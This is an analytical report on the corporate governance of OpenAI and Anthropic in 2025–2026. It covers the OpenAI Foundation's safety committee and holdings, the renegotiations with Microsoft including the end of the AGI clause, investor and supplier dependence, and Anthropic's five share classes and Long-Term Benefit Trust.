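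The employees the committee borrows from OpenAI Group know the models, but their careers depend on the executives whose decisions the committee reviews. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer even provides part of the annual training that teaches directors to keep their two sets of duties separate. The committee would be stronger with a few technical staff who answered only to Kolter.

Kolter testified that nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority. That is encouraging, but a committee with no staff of its own may not know which questions would have met resistance.

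### A charity with one investment

At the end of 2025, the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025.

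This was about 0.02% of its wealth, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Foundation had held its new shares for only two months. It has since given more, approving $1 billion in grants and paying out several hundred million in the eight months to December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). An American private foundation would normally have to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which on $167 billion is more than $8 billion. The Foundation has promised $25 billion in total, without a timetable.

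Some of the spending may also help OpenAI Group. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain observed that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their own funds. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have contributed too, the Foundation has saved it money.

What the Foundation owns matters more for control than how fast it spends. If halting an important release reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $14 billion on its shares alone, based on 2025 figures. That is more than 300 times what it gave away that year. Its directors would not lose this money personally, but they would have to give up a great deal of medical research or other charity to prevent a harm that might never have happened.

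The charter is unclear about how directors should handle this. The Foundation is a stockholder, and directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on a safety question. But the Foundation's money also pays for work towards the mission, which is the one thing they must consider. A director who wanted to approve the release could make that argument in good faith.

The warrant makes the conflict worse, because it pays nothing even if OpenAI's share price rises ninefold. Not For Private Gain warns that it could bias the committee towards speed. The warrant also gives the Foundation some reason to be careful, since a serious accident over the fifteen years could ruin the share price. Still, a charity with more varied investments would find it easier to say no.

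The Foundation could become such a charity by selling some of its ordinary shares. It would still appoint every director, because that right comes from the Class N shares. But each sale would make it easier for other stockholders to remove the directors it appoints.

### Is the Foundation's control an illusion?

Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

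Weissman spoke in the same month that the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, which counts against his view, though he could answer that the decision didn't last. He also spoke before Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay models twice. Weissman was right that the legal power proves little until someone uses it, but "illusory" now seems too strong.

Jennings said that the agreement "requires primacy for safety and security". Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected, partly because the attorneys general can enforce the Foundation directors' legal duty to the mission. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law, told Stokel-Walker that the protections were stronger than those in earlier proposals. But she said that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

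People disagree about this partly because they compare the result with different things. Not For Private Gain judged it a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan and a "significant downgrade" from the structure that preceded that plan, and both judgements are correct. The attorneys general preserved a lot that OpenAI had proposed to abolish. But the nonprofit used to be entitled to put the mission first in every decision, and now it can insist on this only for safety and security.

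The Foundation's right to appoint directors also protects OpenAI from its investors, however those directors use their power. Founders of technology companies often keep special voting shares for this purpose. In February 2025, when Musk was trying to buy OpenAI, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could help OpenAI resist an unwanted bid. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the directors turned out to be loyal to the company rather than the mission, the Foundation's power would mainly strengthen them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. This would free OpenAI from its investors' control without binding it any more closely to its mission.

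## Did new investors and suppliers make OpenAI more independent?

Microsoft could influence OpenAI without votes because it supplied OpenAI's compute and held a licence to its technology. The two companies renegotiated these terms three times between January 2025 and April 2026. Each time, Microsoft gave up some exclusive rights and got something in return.

| | What OpenAI gained | What OpenAI gave |
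|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Permission to buy new compute elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it | A large new commitment to buy from Azure, Microsoft's cloud |
| October 2025 | Free choice of supplier for new compute; joint products with other companies; Microsoft's consent to the restructuring | $250 billion of further Azure purchases; a longer and wider licence; its sole power to declare artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
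| April 2026 | Sales on any cloud; an end to Microsoft's exclusive licence; a cap on its payments to Microsoft | Its share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI models; any chance of ending its own payments early by reaching AGI |

### January 2025: the right to be asked first

Microsoft (2025) announced in January that it would replace its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new compute with a right of first refusal, meaning a right to be asked first. This right can still deter rivals. If Oracle, a software and cloud company, spends three months planning a data centre for OpenAI and Microsoft then takes the order, Oracle has wasted its time, so it would do better to bid only for projects it expects Microsoft to refuse.

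OpenAI got this change because it wanted more compute than Microsoft was providing and had found others to pay for it. Altman had complained several times about a lack of capacity, according to heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft*. On the day of Microsoft's announcement, OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI data centres. DatacenterDynamics reported that its equity funders were OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. Microsoft was a technology partner but put in no equity.

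Microsoft probably lost little from the change. It kept its share of OpenAI's revenue and remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API, while other companies paid for some of the new data centres. It also had a reason to reduce its control over OpenAI, because the CMA was still examining the partnership and later counted this change in Microsoft's favour.

### October 2025: freedom to buy elsewhere, and $250 billion for Azure

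Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal after nine months under the October 2025 agreement, which also included its consent to OpenAI's restructuring.

According to OpenAI, it could now develop products with other companies, although any API products had to run on Azure. It could sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria". It hasn't published those criteria, but the contract evidently still limited what it could give away, as it had in 2019.

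Besides the Azure purchases, Microsoft gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Until OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft had to stay within limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology for this work, but those limits were far above what the leading models of the time required.

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent by the end of the year to secure SoftBank's investment, which weakened its position. But it also had bargaining power because it alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and observers saw this as a way for it to end or change Microsoft's rights, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

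### How the AGI clause was supposed to work

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The contract, which became public at the Musk trial, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's published Charter.

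The nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft would have no commercial rights to a system the board had declared to be AGI, so the directors could keep it off the market, run it only for research, or sell access on their own terms.

The AGI clause safeguarded the mission by preventing Microsoft from using its licence to sell the most powerful systems, the ones the mission is about, against the directors' wishes. It also worked together with the profit caps. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the financial columnist Matt Levine, who in 2023 imagined the board writing investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to running OpenAI for humanity.

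### Why the board would have struggled to use it

The 2019 definition was too vague to settle a dispute worth billions of dollars. A system might outperform most accountants and programmers but be unable to repair a pipe, and a judge couldn't tell from the contract's definition how to weigh these jobs against each other. Microsoft would very probably have challenged any declaration it disliked.

The 2023 agreement made the test for AGI more precise but less useful. Willison cites a report by the technology news site The Information that the agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft's return was capped at a total of $92 billion. OpenAI could therefore cut Microsoft off only once it was able to pay nearly all the money it could ever owe Microsoft.

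A profit test also has little to do with danger. A harmless advertising system might count as AGI if it were extremely profitable. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon but would earn only $5 billion, it wouldn't count, and Microsoft would keep its rights.

Even with a perfect definition of AGI, the directors would have found it hard to declare that OpenAI had built it. Until 2025, doing so would have meant taking the most valuable product in OpenAI's history away from Microsoft while relying on Microsoft's data centres to run it. Microsoft could also have questioned their motives, because OpenAI stood to gain from owning such a product alone. The board never declared AGI, and nobody knows whether it would have been willing to.

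### When did the safeguard end?

The important change for OpenAI's mission came in October 2025, although most commentators date the end of the AGI clause to April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause was dead.

Under the October 2025 agreement, a panel of independent experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the change could have been an improvement, since a court would find it harder to dismiss the experts' judgement as self-serving. The same agreement extended Microsoft's licence through 2032 and applied it to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so even a verified declaration would not have kept the most powerful models from Microsoft.

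The remaining consequences of declaring AGI were mostly commercial. A verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, along with Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI and much less of a safety reason. The April 2026 amendment removed the link between AGI and the revenue payments. One advantage is that OpenAI's directors can now discuss how capable a model is without putting those payments at risk.

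OpenAI hasn't explained what the "safety guardrails" are or who enforces them. The October terms also gave Microsoft rights, until 2030 or verified AGI, to research that included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". If the Foundation's safety committee stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, Microsoft might still have rights to it. The published terms don't make clear whether the committee could stop Microsoft from selling it.

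OpenAI's newer investors have never accepted a limit of this kind. When Altman announced Amazon's investment in February 2026, he told CNBC that "we're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", GeekWire reported. The nonprofit's board may never have used the clause, but it had some value, because Microsoft wanted it removed. OpenAI gave up this protection for its mission as part of a deal that mostly brought it commercial freedom.

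### Amazon's $50 billion

Amazon and OpenAI signed a nondisclosure agreement in May 2023, nearly three years before they announced their deal. GeekWire suggests that Microsoft's rights were probably one reason for the wait. Before October 2025, OpenAI couldn't develop products jointly with Amazon, and Microsoft could claim any new order OpenAI placed for compute.

Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March 2026 and $35 billion later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it could invest the $35 billion at any time, but had to do so once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States. That obligation would expire at the end of 2028. Amazon removed the milestones and some of the events that would let it withdraw from the deal before publishing the contract.

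Amazon would also no longer owe the $35 billion if the two companies' collaboration agreement ended. OpenAI therefore had good reason to avoid a dispute over the agreement in the spring of 2026, when Amazon had yet to pay 70% of its investment.

This influence didn't last long. Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion by the end of July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI hadn't listed its shares, and Amazon didn't explain why it had paid. OpenAI may have met the secret milestones, or Amazon may have wanted the shares regardless.

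Amazon still matters to OpenAI as a supplier, distributor and customer. OpenAI expanded its existing $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years (OpenAI, 2026). It promised to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, which would draw roughly as much power as two large nuclear plants produce. Amazon became the only outside cloud to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, and can adapt OpenAI's models for its own products.

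### April 2026: sales on any cloud

The Amazon deal had to fit around Microsoft's remaining rights. In a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without retaining anything from earlier ones. The main product OpenAI and Amazon planned to build together was "stateful", meaning it would keep track of earlier work. Microsoft would also receive a share of OpenAI's revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers.

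Two months later Microsoft gave up most of these restrictions. OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue, but only through 2030 and up to an undisclosed total cap. It must also launch its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft can't and chooses not to support what they need.

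Neither company has explained why Microsoft agreed. The most likely reason is that OpenAI needed Microsoft less than before. It had closed a funding round in March with $122 billion in commitments (Radar Digital, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, 2026), and Amazon was ready to sell OpenAI's models. This roughly fits the bargaining model, in which a lab with a better outside option gets better terms.

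Microsoft had its own reasons to accept the amendment. It stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and a declaration of AGI could no longer cut off the payments it received from OpenAI. It also had an alternative to OpenAI, having invested $5 billion in Anthropic. Both companies could by then leave the partnership more easily than in 2023, so the amendment doesn't prove that OpenAI forced Microsoft to give way.

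### The other backers

OpenAI's main backers now have quite different relationships with it.

| Backer | As investor | As supplier | As customer or distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A little over $13 billion by early 2025 | Azure | Uses OpenAI's models in its Copilot assistant and sells them on Azure |
| Amazon | $50 billion | Cloud services and Trainium chips | Adapts the models for its own products and sells Frontier |
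| SoftBank | $64.6 billion | Helps fund Stargate | – |
| Nvidia | $30 billion announced in February 2026 | Chips | – |
| Oracle | Equity in Stargate, not OpenAI itself | Stargate partner | – |
| MGX | Equity in Stargate | Helps fund Stargate | – |

OpenAI also plans to raise money on the stock market. According to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, the company confirmed in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing, at a time when investors valued it at $852 billion. Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation and that the possible delay had hurt SoftBank. Radar Digital reported that by December OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027.

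A stock market listing would let OpenAI raise money from thousands of stockholders who have no private contract with it and can't threaten it individually. But they could sell their shares on the day OpenAI announced a delay, and the lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and reduce the value of employees' shares.

### What several backers can't protect against

Having several backers best protects OpenAI from demands that would benefit only one of them. In 2023 Nadella objected to possible directors because of their ties to Google and Amazon. If he objected today, OpenAI would risk less by ignoring him, because it can buy compute from Amazon or Oracle and raise money from SoftBank. Amazon would also find it hard to keep OpenAI's models off Azure, since Microsoft has a licence until 2032.

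But OpenAI can't play its backers off against each other when they all want the same thing, and they all benefit from its growth. Investors' shares become more valuable, cloud companies sell more compute, and Nvidia sells more chips. Microsoft also has a reason to want that growth sooner, because its share of OpenAI's revenue ends in 2030. If a safety measure delayed sales, OpenAI might have no backer with a financial reason to support the measure.

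OpenAI's fundraising in the autumn of 2026 illustrates this pressure. In September it tried to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors offered less than it had hoped, so it lowered its target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By early November it had received about $11 billion. Investors were frustrated by its unclear accounts and worried about how fast it was spending, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*. One adviser to wealthy investors said none of their clients was interested.

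OpenAI's revenue growth then stalled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before and about 20% below the company's expectations. Forlini attributed the stall partly to the poor reception of a new model, and shares in several other AI companies fell on the news.

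These investors looked at similar figures and reached similar conclusions without having to coordinate or make threats. Some might have been more patient if OpenAI's revenue had stalled because its directors were holding back a dangerous model, but the revenue figures would have been the same.

### How much has OpenAI promised to spend?

OpenAI's long-term contracts with suppliers put more direct pressure on it, because it has to pay for the compute it has ordered even if it doesn't sell enough to cover the cost.

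The expansion of the Amazon contract averages $12.5 billion a year over eight years. OpenAI and Microsoft haven't disclosed how long OpenAI has to buy the $250 billion of Azure services. If OpenAI also has eight years and spends evenly, that adds $31.25 billion a year, for a total of $43.75 billion a year. This total excludes the original $38 billion Amazon agreement, the Azure commitment of January 2025, and everything OpenAI owes Oracle and other suppliers.

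| OpenAI's revenue | Amount | The two commitments as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 2026 | $35 billion | 125% |
| Annualised, November 2026 | $50 billion | 88% |
| OpenAI's projection for 2027 | $105 billion | 42% |

Actual payments probably start lower and rise as suppliers finish their data centres, so the first row overstates the problem in 2026 and understates it in later years. The result also depends on the length of the Azure contract. Over 12 years, the two commitments would cost about $33 billion a year, which is still two-thirds of the annualised revenue in November.

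The commitments make any loss of revenue harder to absorb. With $50 billion of revenue, OpenAI would have $6.25 billion left for staff and everything else after paying Microsoft and Amazon under these two contracts. Delaying a model might cost it 10% of its revenue, or $5 billion. The contract payments would stay the same, so the amount left would fall by 80%, to $1.25 billion.

OpenAI could survive a $5 billion loss because it doesn't live on revenue alone. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, so the loss would equal about six weeks of cash use. Directors who wanted to delay one model for safety reasons could hardly claim that OpenAI couldn't afford to.

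They would have more trouble with a long slowdown. OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027, Radar Digital reported, but it also expects its revenue to triple that year. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and OpenAI spent as planned, it would use up $95 billion instead. It could cut some of its spending, but not what it has promised to suppliers, unless they agreed to change the contracts.

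Microsoft and OpenAI's other suppliers might agree to relax their terms. Microsoft has changed its terms three times, and a supplier that has built data centres for OpenAI would usually rather accept later payments than see its customer fail. But a supplier that can easily rent those data centres to someone else has less reason to accept a delay. In both of the 2025 renegotiations, OpenAI also gained more freedom to use other suppliers by promising to buy more from Azure, and it now needs faster growth to keep those promises.

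## Who controls Anthropic if Amazon and Google have no votes?

OpenAI's outside stockholders can at least remove a director with two-thirds of all the votes. Anthropic's two largest outside investors, Amazon and Google, generally can't vote. Investors bought about $81 billion of shares when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever. Public stockholders can vote, but however many shares they buy, they have at most 49.9% of the general stockholder vote, which isn't enough to win.

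### Five classes of shares

Founders who want to keep control of a listed company usually create two kinds of common stock, one for themselves and one for everybody else. Anthropic has five kinds. Only Class A is for sale, as *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
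| A | The public, and the co-founders | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly "strategic business partners", including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote | No |
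| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

A non-voting Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake to pension funds, for example, the funds could vote those shares. Delaware law also gives a non-voting class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm that class in particular. Amazon and Google seem to own most of Class N, so they could probably block such an amendment. This vote protects their investment but doesn't let them direct Anthropic.

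Anthropic's seven co-founders together have 50.1% of the votes but only about 10% of the shares. The 10% is an estimate based on Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 846.8 million Class N shares. Lichtenberg put that at about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, and the co-founders own about 240 million each. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but Lichtenberg calculated that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote. Issuing new shares doesn't reduce that say either.

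Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) points out that the group leaves out Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still considers "fair to refer to" as a co-founder.

A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can settle most questions that come before stockholders. Those four would together own less than 6% of the company. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which gives public stockholders their best chance of deciding the outcome. For example, if Class A holders favour a proposal by 60 to 40, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal passes.

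### Who elects the seven directors?

In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger loops worked out who filled each seat shortly before the listing. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report on an early copy of the prospectus, described the arrangement that would replace that structure.

| Who elects | Before the listing | After the listing |
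|---|---|---|
| The LTBT | 4 directors: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | 4 directors |
| Common stockholders | 2 directors: Dario and Daniela Amodei | None separately |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | 1 director: Yasmin Razavi | None |
| Class F and Class A together | – | 3 directors: Dario and Daniela Amodei, and one whom Anthropic had yet to name in September |

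The founders can fill all three seats in the last row if four of them agree. Outside investors lost the one seat they could fill on their own. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, so these investors had a chance to object. They may have valued a listing more than one director out of seven.

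The founders also have a say in who stands for election to the board. Because the LTBT elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported.

Under the original plan, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees were to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that directors appointed by the trust became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined the board. In May, Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned. The trustees had still not replaced him in early October, which left three directors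 elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The chief executive breaks ties on Anthropic's board, so Dario Amodei had the deciding vote on any question that divided the two groups, unless he had a conflict of interest.

The trustees could have restored the trust's majority themselves by appointing someone, but they left the seat empty for more than four months while Anthropic prepared the largest listing in history. They may have been looking for the right person, but a body that exists to elect a majority of the board should treat the loss of that majority as urgent.

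### Could the directors dismiss the chief executive?

If the trustees came to believe that Dario Amodei was taking reckless risks, they couldn't dismiss him. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reported that the trust could stop company decisions, but the trustees can do so only through directors who agree with them.

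If all four of the trust's directors want Amodei to go, they can outvote the other three, assuming an ordinary majority is enough. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help him at this point, because stockholders don't choose the chief executive. If one of the four hesitates, the trustees can remove that director and elect another, but the new director would owe duties to Anthropic and couldn't simply promise to vote as the trustees wished.

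If the board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he would probably keep his influence. He would still be a director, because the founders' votes fill his seat. A co-founder leaves Founder LLC if he quits, dies or sells too many shares, or if the company removes him for "cause", so Amodei would apparently keep his vote there too if the board dismissed him without cause.

The founders could also resist the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concluded that the founders can overrule the LTBT if the employees join them. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had no vote and could reverse their board's decision only by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could vote with their founders without giving up a salary and possibly a fortune in shares, so the founders would need much less commitment from their staff than Altman needed from his. The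 staff could still threaten to resign, and Amazon or Google could offer to hire them, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff.

During the vacancy, the trust's directors couldn't have taken even the first step on their own, because they held three of the six votes, which isn't a majority. The other three belonged to Amodei, his sister and the investors' director.

### Who can change or end the trust?

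Long before the listing, critics worried that investors could override the trust. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023 that, because the trust was an experiment, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

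The size of that supermajority was hard to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automatically checked reference entry, lists two ways the trust's provisions could be amended before November 2025. One required 75% of the voting power, and the other required majorities of particular groups, including the founders and holders of preferred stock. Non-voting preferred shares did not count toward the 75%, so an investor that held only those shares could not take part in that vote. Amazon and Google therefore seem to have been less of a threat to the trust than Anthropic's venture capital investors, who owned voting shares.

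The ordinary way to amend the charter wouldn't work if the trust resisted. Delaware law requires the board to propose the amendment first, and a board with a trust-elected majority could refuse. Before the listing, converting the Class T share into an ordinary share also required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Loops inferred that any way to override the trustees had to be in the trust's governing agreement.

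If Mowshowitz is right about the new arrangement, Amazon, Google and the public can't end the trust by themselves, which answers the critics' objection. But the arrangement also creates a new objection, because the founders can overrule the trust with their employees' help, and the trustees are supposed to oversee the founders.

How much protection this leaves depends on the employees. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they know far more about its models than an outside stockholder does. They might well refuse to help the founders remove a trustee who had warned of a real danger. But they would hear about a boardroom dispute mostly from the founders, who are also their managers. Employees with shares in Anthropic would also lose money if the trustees delayed an important product. OpenAI's staff were in much the same position when they signed their letter.

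The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. Class A holders could then fill the three seats that the founders fill now, but the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't win all three seats at once. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would go on electing a majority of the board, with no founders' vote to counter it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't care about its mission gets the Class T share. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

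In early October 2026, shortly before the listing, loops noted that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that the trust had apparently signed. The voting agreement could require the trustees to choose directors in a certain way. An investors' rights agreement, also unpublished, probably gave the investors' director extra powers. Loops hoped the listing would make these documents public.

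The trust agreement can give investors rights that don't appear in any table of votes. According to a 2023 account by Morley and colleagues, quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, groups of stockholders can enforce the agreement if they have held enough of the company for long enough. An investor without a vote might therefore be able to take the trustees to court. Whether Amazon or Google could do so depends on how the agreement counts non-voting shares.

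The trustees have a useful right to advance notice. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If Amazon asked for a copy of such a model, the trustees would learn of it in time to ask their directors to refuse.

### What Amazon and Google have instead of votes

Anthropic was valued at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. At that price, Amazon's projected 14.7% stake was worth $257 billion and Google's 13.7% stake was worth $240 billion. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting its loans. Court filings that The New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google had agreed to own no more than 15% of Anthropic and had no votes, no board seat and no right to observe board meetings.

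That cap limits Google's share of Anthropic's profit, but not Anthropic's dependence on Google. Google could stay at 13.7% and still supply more of Anthropic's compute every year.

In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic. It paid $10 billion immediately and made the other $30 billion conditional on milestones, Nolan (2026) reported. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion in total, also partly tied to milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. How these conditions affect Anthropic's mission depends on what the milestones are. A revenue target would give Anthropic a reason to release a model sooner, while a target for building data centres would not.

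These instalments would have given Google and Amazon a lot of influence over a poorer company. But Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before the listing, so it could easily do without Google's remaining $30 billion. Aghion and Bolton's model suggested that an entrepreneur with savings can refuse an investor, and Anthropic has saved more than almost any other young company.

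Anthropic can now find new sources of money much more easily than new sources of chips. Mowshowitz put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Fortune reported that an updated filing in early November showed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. At that rate, the commitments in the filing equal about 13 years of revenue.

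If Anthropic pays for the commitments in equal amounts over ten years, they will cost it $89.5 billion a year. Its revenue would have to grow by almost a third to cover them, before paying any employees. Over 15 years they would cost about $60 billion a year, which its current revenue would just about cover. Anthropic has grown much faster than this in the past, but like OpenAI, it now needs to keep growing to pay its suppliers.

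Anthropic has at least spread its commitments across several suppliers. Besides agreeing to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon, it announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips. A month later it committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. No supplier has had the exclusive position at Anthropic that Microsoft had at OpenAI until 2025. Because Anthropic can run its models on three kinds of chip, it can also threaten to move work from one to another.

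Anthropic can move work to another supplier only if that supplier has spare chips. Fortune reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that buys compute at short notice has little bargaining power. If Amazon delivered new data centres six months late, Anthropic could probably find replacements, but it might have to slow its research or pay far more.

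**Customers.** Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or nearly $15 billion. Amazon and Google also sell their own models, and since April Amazon has been free to sell OpenAI's as well. Amazon's cloud customers can therefore choose between Claude and a competitor in the same place. Amazon could hurt Anthropic without breaking their contract by recommending the competitor first.

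Amazon has a good reason not to do this. In November, its stake in Anthropic was worth about four times as much as a 5% stake in OpenAI at OpenAI's latest valuation. If a quarrel reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would lose nearly $26 billion on paper. Augment cites a Fortune report that Anthropic's rising value had produced roughly half of the recent AI profit gains at both Amazon and Google. If either company badly damaged Anthropic, it would have to explain the loss to its own stockholders.

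This mutual dependence discourages Amazon and Google from punishing Anthropic over something minor, but it also gives them a strong interest in Anthropic's growth. If Anthropic's directors wanted to stop selling a profitable model, Amazon and Google, its largest investors and main distributors, would lose money and would probably object.

### What Anthropic told investors about these conflicts

Anthropic warned buyers that its cloud partners are also its competitors. It also warned that its governance structure might lead it to act against its own financial interests, even in the long term, and so lower the price of Class A shares. It added that owners of those shares would generally be unable to change the result of a stockholder vote.

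American companies list even remote risks, partly so that nobody can later accuse them of hiding one. The warnings therefore show that Anthropic has kept the right to put its mission ahead of profit, but not that it intends to use that right often. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing does give some examples of restraint, such as Anthropic's decision not to build image and video generators.

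Investors who read the warnings before buying can hardly claim to be surprised if Anthropic delays a model, which makes a costly decision somewhat easier to defend. They can still sell, though. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. Both movements also affected employees who own shares.

### What the UK regulator decided in 2024

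The CMA let both partnerships proceed in 2024, for different reasons. In September it decided that it couldn't review Amazon's, because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together didn't reach the 25% share of supply that would also have allowed a review. It therefore didn't need to decide how much influence Amazon had. In November it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

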